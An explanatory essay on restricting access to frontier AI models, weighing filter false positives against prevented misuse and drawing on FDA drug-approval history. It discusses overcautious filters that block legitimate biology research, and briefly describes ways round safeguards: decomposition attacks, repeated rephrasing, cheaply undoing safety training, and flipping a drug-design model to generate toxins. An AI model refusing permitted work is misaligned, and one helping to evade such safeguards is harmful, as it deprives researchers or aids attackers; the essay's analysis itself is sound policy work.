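# Restricting access to powerful AI: what safety costs, and what drug regulation can teach

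## What restricting access to an AI model means

Restrictions on access to AI are limits that a developer or government sets on who may use an AI model, which of its abilities they may use, and for what purpose. In 2026 such limits became common for the most capable systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three leading American developers, each released at least one new model only to a selected group that year. They said they aimed to prevent misuse, especially cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons. The limits also affect people who plan no misuse, such as virologists, hospital security teams and companies in excluded countries. Developers, officials, scientists and security researchers disagree about how heavy this burden is and whether it has to be heavy.

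### Models as services and models as files

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples from 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers looked for a fixed threshold and settled on the amount of computation used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Computation gives a clean cutoff, but Elizabeth Seger, who directs digital policy research at the British think tank Demos, told the Carnegie Council that it is a terrible proxy for what a model can do.

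A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Seger compares them to an MP3 file, which looks like a random string of numbers until a player turns it into music. Someone who uses a model as a service types requests into a website or sends them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and every request passes through systems the developer runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and once they have, the developer can no longer control how it is used.

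At that point, according to Toh and Jain, the developer can no longer watch how people use the copy, slow them down, cut them off, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The new holder can also retrain it. One team that Toh and Jain cite undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Some arrangements fall between closed and open. Seger mentions APIs that let customers train a model further on their own data without holding the weights. A developer can also keep a model closed while it studies the effects, then open it later.

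### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the idea that a developer can control the use of a model without publishing it "structured access". *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that software, including an AI model, is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Debate about risky AI research had mostly been about which information to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane thought this could never work well for know-how, because no level of knowledge limits a user to doing good things with it. Microsoft researchers ran into this difficulty with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code could use the model without restriction, while everyone else could not generate text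 with it at all.

Information can also spread beyond the people who were given it, and nobody can take it back. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model case by case with academic researchers and others, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". A week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

Letting people use a model without giving them a copy avoids both problems. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. This kind of access requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and a second layer of controls to stop users from getting around them by altering or copying the model. Use controls can be built into the software or the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to give medical diagnoses could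 remove medical text from the training data, but this would weaken the model for everyone, including medical students. Or it could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses, which would leave the model's abilities intact but put the burden on applicants. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI was already offering its GPT-3 models only to approved users, through a web interface and an API. Companies that make DNA to order similarly screen what their customers ask for.

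### Why biology and cybersecurity

Developers restrict these two fields most because so much of the work in them is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same request or knowledge. A security researcher may need to reproduce an attack to fix the vulnerability it exploits. Seger and colleagues note that a tool for discovering drugs can also discover toxins. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told TIME magazine that cyberdefence looks much like cyberattack and that scientific research looks much like making a bioweapon, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, which relays the TIME article in Bulgarian.

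Dual use is not enough reason to restrict a model, because it would also justify restricting library books. The case for restriction also depends on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Anthropic cited marginal risk when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, arguing that models of that class could give attackers help they could not get elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. By contrast, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risk that other public models did not also carry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

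The marginal risk is harder to estimate in biology. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026 as concluding that general-purpose systems can supply laboratory instructions and troubleshooting relevant to biological and chemical weapons. The report also stressed how uncertain the added danger is, since producing an effective weapon still involves practical barriers that instructions don't remove.

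### The forms a restriction can take

Developers and governments have six main ways to restrict a model, and they often combine them.

- A developer can withhold a model from the public with no date for general release. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which went to about 40 organisations, by the count in The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*.
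- It can delay. Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and widening access later. Google announced its newest model on 30 September 2026, in a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and vetted cybersecurity experts got it first, as Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for everyone, so the public waited about two weeks.
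- It can filter requests. A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. The developer can then refuse the request, or use a fallback, which means sending it to a less capable model instead. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model at two levels of access, with some of the filters lifted for Mythos users.
- It can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, by choosing the training so that the model never acquires a given ability. Shevlane's early and crude example is GPT-2, which OpenAI first released only in smaller sizes. Those were worse at writing fake news, and worse at everything else.
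- It can verify users. Verified access means fewer restrictions for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked; companies often call it trusted access. OpenAI divided its GPT-5.5 model this way in May 2026, with ordinary filters for the public, looser ones for defensive security work and the loosest for authorised testers of computer systems. It was still reserving new cyber models for approved users in August, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported.
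- A government or a company can exclude whole countries. In June 2026 a directive from President Trump barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. Safety is only one reason for such gaps. The writer Anton Leicht argues that serving each further country or firm is expensive for developers, so some may go without simply because they are not worth the cost.

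Any check that sorts the safe from the dangerous makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request, user or product that the check blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through.

### What counts as inclusive access

Access restrictions can limit how many people may use a model and, separately, how much of its ability each person gets. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was released to roughly 20 customers at first, and Fable 5 to anyone willing to pay. But at launch Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, so a biologist with a subscription counted as a user but got little of Fable's new ability in her own field.

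Access also comes with terms, including the price and what a user must prove or give up. OpenAI requires individuals with its highest level of cyber access to use phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models, including that of business customers, for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. A commentary in The Wire, an Indian news site, proposes that contracts with government and regulated industries forbid developers from changing such retention rules on their own after signing.

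Finally, someone has to decide on these restrictions. The Trump administration approved the first customers for Sol, and OpenAI went along while saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Wire worries about companies having this control. It wants India to reserve computing power for its own security research, so that the work never depends on whether a foreign vendor's filter classifies Indian defence as an attack. Wide access does not settle the question of control either, because, as Shevlane points out, publishing a model lets users do as they like with it without giving anyone a say over what others do.

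Seger and colleagues similarly divide "democratising AI" into wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits, and public control over decisions. These goals can conflict. If the public wants only a few people to have access to a dangerous tool, public control leads to restricted use. Many people can still benefit from a tool that few may use. For example, a drug-discovery system open only to vetted researchers can yield medicines for anyone who needs them. This argument is weaker when people benefit mainly by using the tool themselves, as when a small company checks its own code for flaws.

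### Two claims about the price of safety

People on both sides of the policy argument hold that safety requires real losses in access and usefulness. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told TIME that chatbots' refusals to discuss certain virus mutations frustrate researchers, but that refusing is right. Opponents of restriction accept the same premise and treat the losses as a reason not to restrict access. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, compared a general-purpose model that nobody can misuse to a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. On this view, the safe version will always be much weaker, and the few who keep the full version will gain power over everyone else. Meta's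 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made a "balance of power" case for wide access, which Open Forum's *Balance of terror* describes and attacks as reckless.

The rival claim is that well-targeted measures can avoid most of the loss. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* takes this position and announces wider access to GPT-Rosalind, a restricted biology model, for vetted developers and government partners. The company argues that trusted access can put defenders ahead, but it also sells that access, so its confidence is weak evidence. Toh and Jain propose a more general design, in which anyone can use small teaching models, even anonymously, and checks on users tighten as models become more capable. Anthropic also leans towards this claim for the future. It expects to narrow its filters as they improve, so the losses could be real at launch but mostly temporary.

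In "The AI Trilemma", an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026, Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described a conflict of this sort in national policy. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and these goals conflict. Mallaby repeated the argument that June in the Council's podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. This only partly supports the claim that losses are unavoidable, because a slower national industry is a different kind of loss from a biologist's blocked question, and a country could suffer either without the other. Mallaby also thinks that political will has been missing, and that good regulation is not hard to design.

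### Three ideas from drug control

Mallaby proposes a federal authority that would test every frontier model before release and could forbid the release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Stanford FSI's *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI* drew the same comparison when GPT-4 was current, noting that unsafe medicines killed many thousands of people in the 19th century before governments introduced drug-safety laws. Under approval regulation, a company may sell a product only after completing required tests and getting a regulator's permission. Since a 1962 law, American drug makers have had to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. Prescription rules apply to drugs already on the market. The patient needs a doctor's authorisation, so a professional weighs benefit against risk in each case. The closest equivalent in AI is verified access,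 though there the seller usually does the checking. Restricted distribution is for a few drugs with grave dangers, such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. Only certified prescribers and pharmacies may supply it, and only to enrolled patients. The release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations was closer to this arrangement.

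## Why blocking misuse also blocks legitimate use

A filter on an AI model, like a medical screening test, has to pick a few harmful cases out of a very large number of harmless ones. It makes mistakes in both directions, as drug regulators do when they approve a dangerous medicine or reject a good one. How much the filter hinders legitimate users depends on three rates. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful.

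People tend to forget the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. In biology it is tiny, because hardly anyone who asks about viruses wants to start an epidemic. If harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 500,000 to one, even a filter that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests will flag 5,000 of them for every harmful request it receives.

### The rule for a single request

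Suppose a developer has to decide whether to block one request. Let p be the chance that the sender is malicious, H the harm that a block would avert if so, and L the value that a legitimate user would lose. Answering has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. So the developer should block when

p × H > (1 − p) × L

or, rearranged, when H / L > (1 − p) / p. The right-hand side is the odds that the sender is harmless. If those odds are 1,000 to 1, a block makes sense only if the harm is more than 1,000 times the loss.

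Medical statisticians use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would agree to a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20% the odds against cancer are four to one, so he is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a developer that blocks every request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of malice is acting as if H were at least about 10,000 times L.

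Both quantities are easy to get wrong. H covers only the marginal risk, so it is close to zero if the attacker can get the same answer from a textbook or an open-weight model, however harmful the plan. L can include losses to people other than the blocked user. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that keeping academics away from frontier models also weakens everyone's ability to find flaws in those models. Restriction can also benefit legitimate users. The paper cites an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it, which would make email less useful to all its honest users.

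### Ten million requests

In this hypothetical example, a developer receives 10 million biology requests, of which 20 are malicious. Its filter flags 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones.

On average, the filter catches 19 of the 20 malicious requests. It also blocks 1% of the 9,999,980 legitimate requests, or about 100,000. That is about 5,300 wrongful blocks for each malicious request caught, so the filter does more good than harm only if catching one malicious request prevents more than about 5,300 times the harm caused by one wrongful block.

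The filter does help distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones. Any given request has a 1 in 500,000 chance of being malicious, while a flagged request has about a 1 in 5,300 chance, which is roughly 95 times as high. But malicious requests are so rare to begin with that almost all flagged requests are still legitimate.

Anderljung and Hazell reach the same result with what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios. The value ratio is the number of misuses per use, times how bad a misuse is relative to the value of a use. The targetedness ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, times how strongly the measure affects the misuses it hits relative to the uses it hits. This last factor allows for restrictions that only partly spoil a use, such as a fallback to a weaker model. With the numbers above, the product of the two ratios exceeds 1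 when H is more than about 5,300 times L.

A more precise filter moves the break-even point a long way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a revised filter cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. With so few attackers, almost every fallback is a false positive, so a similar cut in the example would reduce wrongful blocks from 100,000 to 15,000. Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing also moves the break-even point a long way. If the weaker model preserves 80% of the value of an answer, each wrongful block loses only a fifth as much value as a refusal would.

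The third change is to learn something about the user. Suppose 6 million of the requests come from people whose university or employer has vouched for them, and only one of the 20 malicious requests comes from this group. The developer could then filter only the other 4 million.

| Change to the example | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests affected | H must exceed L by a factor of about |
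|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 100,000 | 5,300 |
| 85% fewer false positives | 19 | 15,000 | 790 |
| Fallback keeps 80% of the value | 19 | 100,000 | 1,050 |
| Only unverified users filtered | 18 | 40,000 | 2,200 |
| All three | 18 | 6,000 | 66 |

Knowing which users are verified is worth more than the row for unverified users shows. Extending the filter to verified users would catch about one more attacker but cause 60,000 more wrongful blocks. If H were 10,000 times L, filtering only unverified users would do more good than harm, and extending the filter to everyone would lose more than a third of that benefit.

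The calculations make the filter look more effective than it is in some ways. The 85% row assumes that the detection rate stays at 95%, but Anthropic says only that its revised filter still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research. A fallback model may also give the attacker some help. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who rephrased the question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Attempts by the same person are not really independent, but a detection rate per request still overstates the protection against someone persistent. Anderljung and Hazell suggest watching each user's behaviour over many requests, which would catch some of these people without asking anybody for identification.

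### Where to set the threshold

Most filters produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the filter blocks something. Lie detectors require the same choice. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical population of 10,000 US government employees that includes 10 spies, and assumes a more accurate test than the research supports. With a low threshold, 1,606 people fail the test, including 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees. With a high threshold, only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

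The strict setting flags about 20 loyal employees for each spy it catches, and the sensitive setting flags about 200. But someone deciding whether to move from strict to sensitive should look at what the change adds. It catches 6 more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. As the filter becomes more sensitive, each additional catch requires flagging more loyal employees, so the average over all catches can look acceptable when the ratio for the last few is not.

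Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 was very broad and caught what the company calls a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic gave two reasons: the potential harm was catastrophic, and building a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. People who wanted Fable for law or programming got it sooner because biologists did not get it at all, and a fair assessment of the broad filter would count that earlier access as a benefit.

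The polygraph report also recommended that a failed test lead to further investigation, never directly to action against an employee. Doctors screen this way, giving many people a cheap test and those who test positive a better one. In the example, adding a second check that is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes would reduce the 100,000 wrongful blocks to 1,000 and still catch 18 attackers. But no better test existed to follow the polygraph. The same is true for some biology requests, because a second filter would read the same words.

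### Requests that look the same from a healer and an attacker

Some false positives are plain mistakes. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes tests of 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them. Refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it. A routine task with an alarming keyword could be refused, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file could get through. A better filter can reduce both wrongful refusals and missed hazards at once.

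Other false positives occur because legitimate work can require the same steps as misuse. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to protect against. Its other example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even a legitimate researcher asking for help with that step would have been asking for help isolating a poison.

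Software for designing drugs has the same problem, because a program that can predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them can also be used to find them. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who worked with MegaSyn, a program that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises toxic ones. The researchers swapped a 1 and a 0 so that it rewarded toxicity instead. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it had generated more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX.

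A filter that reads only text has to treat identical texts identically. Suppose 2,000 vaccine researchers and one attacker all send the same question. The filter can block all 2,001 or none, so stopping the attacker means wrongly blocking 2,000 researchers, however well the filter is trained. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both vaccine designers and someone trying to make a virus that antibodies miss need to know this.

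Attackers can exploit this overlap. In a decomposition attack, someone splits a plainly harmful question into several ordinary ones and combines the answers. A filter can stop this only by blocking the ordinary questions, which also blocks the students and researchers who ask them every day. Letting users explain why they are asking does not help much, since anyone can claim to work on vaccines. Wybitul concludes that the missing information about users has to come from outside the conversation, through identity checks, institutional affiliations or biosafety certificates.

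If a developer asks users to prove who they are only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can only gain, because those who don't provide proof get the refusal they would have had anyway. Wybitul says safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. But a credential is evidence of skill, and skilled people are also the most able to do harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) guesses that someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology is about ten times as likely as an ordinary science or engineering graduate to try to make a virus in a given year, and about twenty times as likely to be able to, even without AI.

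AI help would enable far more people outside the laboratory than inside it to make a virus. In Righetti's scenario, a strong AI assistant doubles the share of the 150,000 laboratory PhDs who could make one, from 20% to 40%, which adds 30,000 people. It raises the share among 20 million graduates from 1% to 11%, which adds 2 million. Checks that keep those 2 million from the riskiest help would still prevent most of the increase, even if a few experts got through.

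The overlap also affects how companies count their errors. Anthropic counts a blocked request as a "false positive" only if it falls outside the restricted category. Virology, toxicology and molecular design fall inside it, so the filter is working as designed when it blocks an honest virologist, though she would count nearly all of her blocked requests as false positives. The 85% improvement mostly helped clinicians and people asking about lab results, symptoms and coursework. Very little changed for virologists, and Anthropic itself says Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

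### Confining the cost to a few requests

People who work on AI safety call the extra cost of making a system safe a safety tax. The usual worry is that a company that pays a heavy tax on everything its models do will lose customers to one that doesn't. But the tax doesn't have to apply to everything. Suppose a developer spends 100 times the normal amount on the riskiest 0.1% of actions, using slower and more heavily vetted models or extra layers of monitoring, and the normal amount on the rest. Its total spending is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or about 1.1 times the normal amount, an increase of about 10%.

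This works only if the developer can find the 0.1%. Sometimes it is obvious. For example, a change to a major company's database needs more care than a change to a test copy. An organisation can also arrange its work to keep the danger in one place. Firms do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else put in a request.

Whether a developer can afford careful review depends on the quality of its first filter. The filter in the worked example flags 1% of requests, and reviewing those at 100 times the normal cost would double the developer's total bill. With 85% fewer false positives, it would flag about 0.15%, and the same review would add about 15%. A more precise filter therefore annoys fewer people and lets the developer examine the remaining cases properly instead of refusing them.

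Wybitul estimates, from data on how people use Anthropic's models, that even a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Filters already in use wrongly refused around 0.5%, so Wybitul thinks developers would find this acceptable, and they probably would. But 0.85% is an average over all users, and the share is close to zero for a programmer and close to 100% for a virologist. The system could therefore affect few queries overall and still make a model useless to virologists, who also work on vaccines.

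The safety tax can change as the technology improves. A safety tax function shows how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability, relative to the work of making it more capable. For a problem with a clean solution, the need for new safety work levels off. For example, once builders have learned to use fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much taller buildings. For an ongoing problem such as computer security, each advance creates new vulnerabilities, so the need keeps growing. Many problems are a mix of the two. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every message slightly longer.

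Whether companies and governments will pay for safety depends a good deal on how high the cost curve peaks, how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts and where the cost settles afterwards. Each level of risk that people will accept has its own curve, and lower risk costs more. Where nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, these curves lie far apart, and two people who agree about the technology can still disagree greatly about how much it should cost to make it safe.

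Fable 5 shows both patterns. The burden its biology filter placed on patients and students peaked at launch in June 2026 and had mostly gone by August. For professional biologists, it was still near its peak. Better filters may reduce that burden too, but they won't remove the part that exists because some of the same biology can be used to heal or to harm. A more capable successor could also start the cycle again, with a greater burden.

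Developers can aim the filters discussed so far at particular uses, but *The Good-Faith Actor Principle* (Nottingham, 2026) argues that some of the loss to legitimate users comes from the model itself. The paper's principle is that a frontier technology should be safe in the hands of people trying to do good, but not necessarily in the hands of people trying to do harm. Making a model safe for everyone means training it to behave more uniformly, which Nottingham thinks can suppress useful variation along with the dangerous kind and make the model brittle. The honest scientist then gets a worse tool even for questions that no filter would flag. Nottingham would rather build the best system for a restricted group and let the public benefit from the results.

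The argument is somewhat persuasive against safety measures that change the model, but less so against separate filters, which a developer can lift for chosen users, as Anthropic does for users of Mythos 5. Nottingham gives no measurements of how much capability is lost. The proposal also works only if developers can keep the system away from bad actors and society doesn't lose too much by leaving most people out. Nottingham is optimistic about both, though only cautiously about the first. The loss from leaving people out is hard to estimate from inside the chosen group, because it includes every use that nobody in the group would have thought of.

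### When the feared harm is enormous

One could object to doing these calculations at all. If a single answer could help someone kill millions of people, then H is far larger than any possible L, and the rule seems to require developers to block everything.

If the harm from misuse, H, has no limit, then the expected harm from answering a request, p × H, is larger than the expected loss from blocking it, (1 − p) × L, for any p above zero. Since p is never exactly zero, the developer should block all of biology and chemistry, and by the same reasoning libraries should be restricted too. But this reasoning also supports answering, since a blocked request might have come from the researcher who would have stopped the next epidemic. An argument that supports both blocking and answering the same request isn't much use, so H needs an estimate and some kind of upper limit.

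Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, has tried to estimate the risk that an individual or a very small group will start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies estimates of how many people could do it, how many would try, how often an attack would take off and how many people would die. Without AI help, the estimated chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year. If AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the chance would rise to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. At the value that US agencies place on a life, those deaths amount to about $100 billion a year in harm, before any safeguards.

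If the 20 malicious requests in the worked example carried a whole year's added risk, valued at $100 billion, catching 19 of them would be worth $95 billion. Even the crude filter would then be worth using as long as a wrongful block cost less than $950,000, and almost no blocked question costs that much. With 10 billion requests a year instead of 10 million, and still only 20 malicious ones, the limit falls to $950. If nine out of ten blocked attackers would also find the same help elsewhere, it falls to $95. That is more than a student's blocked question costs but less than a drug researcher's lost afternoon, so even with a very large H, whether blocking is worthwhile can differ between users.

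Righetti concludes that a risk of this size "demands action, but not overreaction". Anderljung and Hazell add that a very large potential harm is a reason to spend more on designing a targeted restriction. I think the formula supports this, because spending on precision reduces the amount of legitimate use blocked for each misuse caught, while a wider filter increases it.

Other protections also cap H. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. With closed models, protection against attempts to trick them, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. If that is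 right, further restrictions could remove only about 0.1 percentage points of AI-related risk, however large the risk was before these protections.

New evidence can move H in either direction. Most of the same experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Yet high test scores did not translate into help with lab work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on a randomised trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% finished the three main tasks. Of those who also had AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% did, while forecasters had expected 27%. The difference between the two groups was not statistically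 significant. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

So H may have been close to zero for those models and novices, and a filter that blocked 100,000 honest requests would have added very little safety. But the trial was small enough to miss a modest effect, and its models were about a year older than Fable 5, which Anthropic judged capable of giving a malicious actor significant help. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%.

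The upper limit is the weakest part of any such estimate. Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Much of the expected toll comes from a small chance of very large epidemics. Most of the sources that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, and leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cuts this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Someone who thinks a lone attacker couldn't cause such an epidemic can reasonably drop it from H, but including it means accepting several times as many wrongful blocks to stop the same amount of misuse.

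## What approval before sale has cost and saved in medicine

Since 1938, American companies have had to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, so medicine has a long record of both kinds of error, letting bad drugs through and holding good ones back. Economists have tried to measure the harms and benefits since the 1970s, but they still disagree about whether some of the largest changes to the rules did good or harm, partly because one bad decision about a drug can outweigh years of good ones.

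### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

According to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*, a company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals to answer basic questions about safety. It sends the FDA its animal results and toxicity data before giving the drug to people. Three phases of human trials follow. In phase 1, the FDA says, the company usually tests the drug on 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, it tests the drug on up to several hundred patients to check for side effects and signs that the drug works. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients, takes one to four years and provides most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass phase 3, so about 6% pass all three.

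The company then files a New Drug Application, which the FDA's *Step 4* says should give a full account of the drug. A review team examines all the data and decides whether to approve the drug. Monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale, sometimes with further trials of several thousand people.

Monitoring matters because trials are too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is only about a 26% chance that even one of them will have liver failure, but if a million people go on to take it, about 100 will. Extra cases of a common illness are even harder to notice, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

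### Two disasters and two laws

Before 1938 a company could sell a drug in America without testing whether it was poisonous. The FDA asked for a new law in 1933, but the bill stalled in Congress for five years. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacteria, in diethylene glycol, a toxic relative of antifreeze, and sold the liquid as a medicine. It killed 107 people by the FDA's count, and 105 by the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). Many of them were children. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the bill's supporters and opponents had already settled most of their arguments by then, and the deaths hastened its passage. From 1938 a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object.

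The 1962 law grew out of a campaign about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in 1959 at which witnesses accused companies of selling new drugs of doubtful value at high prices. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have acted if thalidomide had not caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, and the news from Europe alarmed the public.

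Besides requiring proof of effectiveness, the new law removed the 180-day limit and let the FDA regulate how companies tested drugs on people. Only the last of these changes had much to do with how thalidomide had reached Americans. Studies of what happened after 1962 measure the effect of these changes, not of the safety review that had already kept thalidomide off the market.

### Why the victims of delay are harder to see

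Someone harmed by a bad drug can be identified through their prescription and may sue. It is harder to identify people who die while a good drug is under review, because they die of the disease and their families may never learn that the drug existed. If a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, approving it a year late means that 5,000 people die whom it would have saved, but nobody could list them. The loss is even harder to see when a company abandons a promising compound because the tests would cost too much, since then even the regulator doesn't know what patients have missed.

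An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be slow. This doesn't prove that the FDA is too slow, since other pressures, such as those from companies or patients, could make officials too quick. But a count of scandals will almost completely miss the harm from delaying or rejecting good drugs. To estimate that harm, economists have to work out which drugs people would have had under different rules.

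### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Peltzman made the first well-known attempt to measure how the 1962 law affected the number of new drugs. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To separate the law's effect from other causes, he fitted a model to data from 1948–62 that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than companies introduced.

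How much patients lost depends on whether the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman tested this by looking at how demand for new drugs changed after their launch. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, they should have prescribed less of each new drug as they learned the truth. Overall demand barely fell, so Peltzman concluded that most of the pre-1962 drugs had been worth buying. He estimated that patients lost far more by missing out on useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

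Peltzman also used the American Medical Association's evaluations to classify individual drugs. Of 80 drugs from 1960–62, he classed eight as ineffective or unproven and another eight as no better than a cheaper drug. Of 94 drugs from 1964–70, the numbers were two and seven. The combined share fell from 20% to about 10%. Peltzman gave this little weight, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time and the sums of money were small. But the share of ineffective or unproven drugs alone fell from 10% to 2%, as one would expect if the law was working as Congress intended.

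The estimate has other weaknesses. Steady demand is evidence of a drug's effectiveness only if doctors can tell whether it works, and many patients get better whatever they take, which is why trials need a comparison group. Peltzman's best reply is that the 16 doubtful drugs from before 1962 lost about 13% of their market share each year, so doctors did learn something. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. The claim that numbers would have recovered without the law depends on a model fitted to 15 years of data. The paper also leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, so its estimate omits the benefit of any disasters that the stricter testing rules prevented.

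McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the paper within two years. A 1977 essay in *Regulation*, a magazine now archived by the libertarian Cato Institute, says policymakers gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception."

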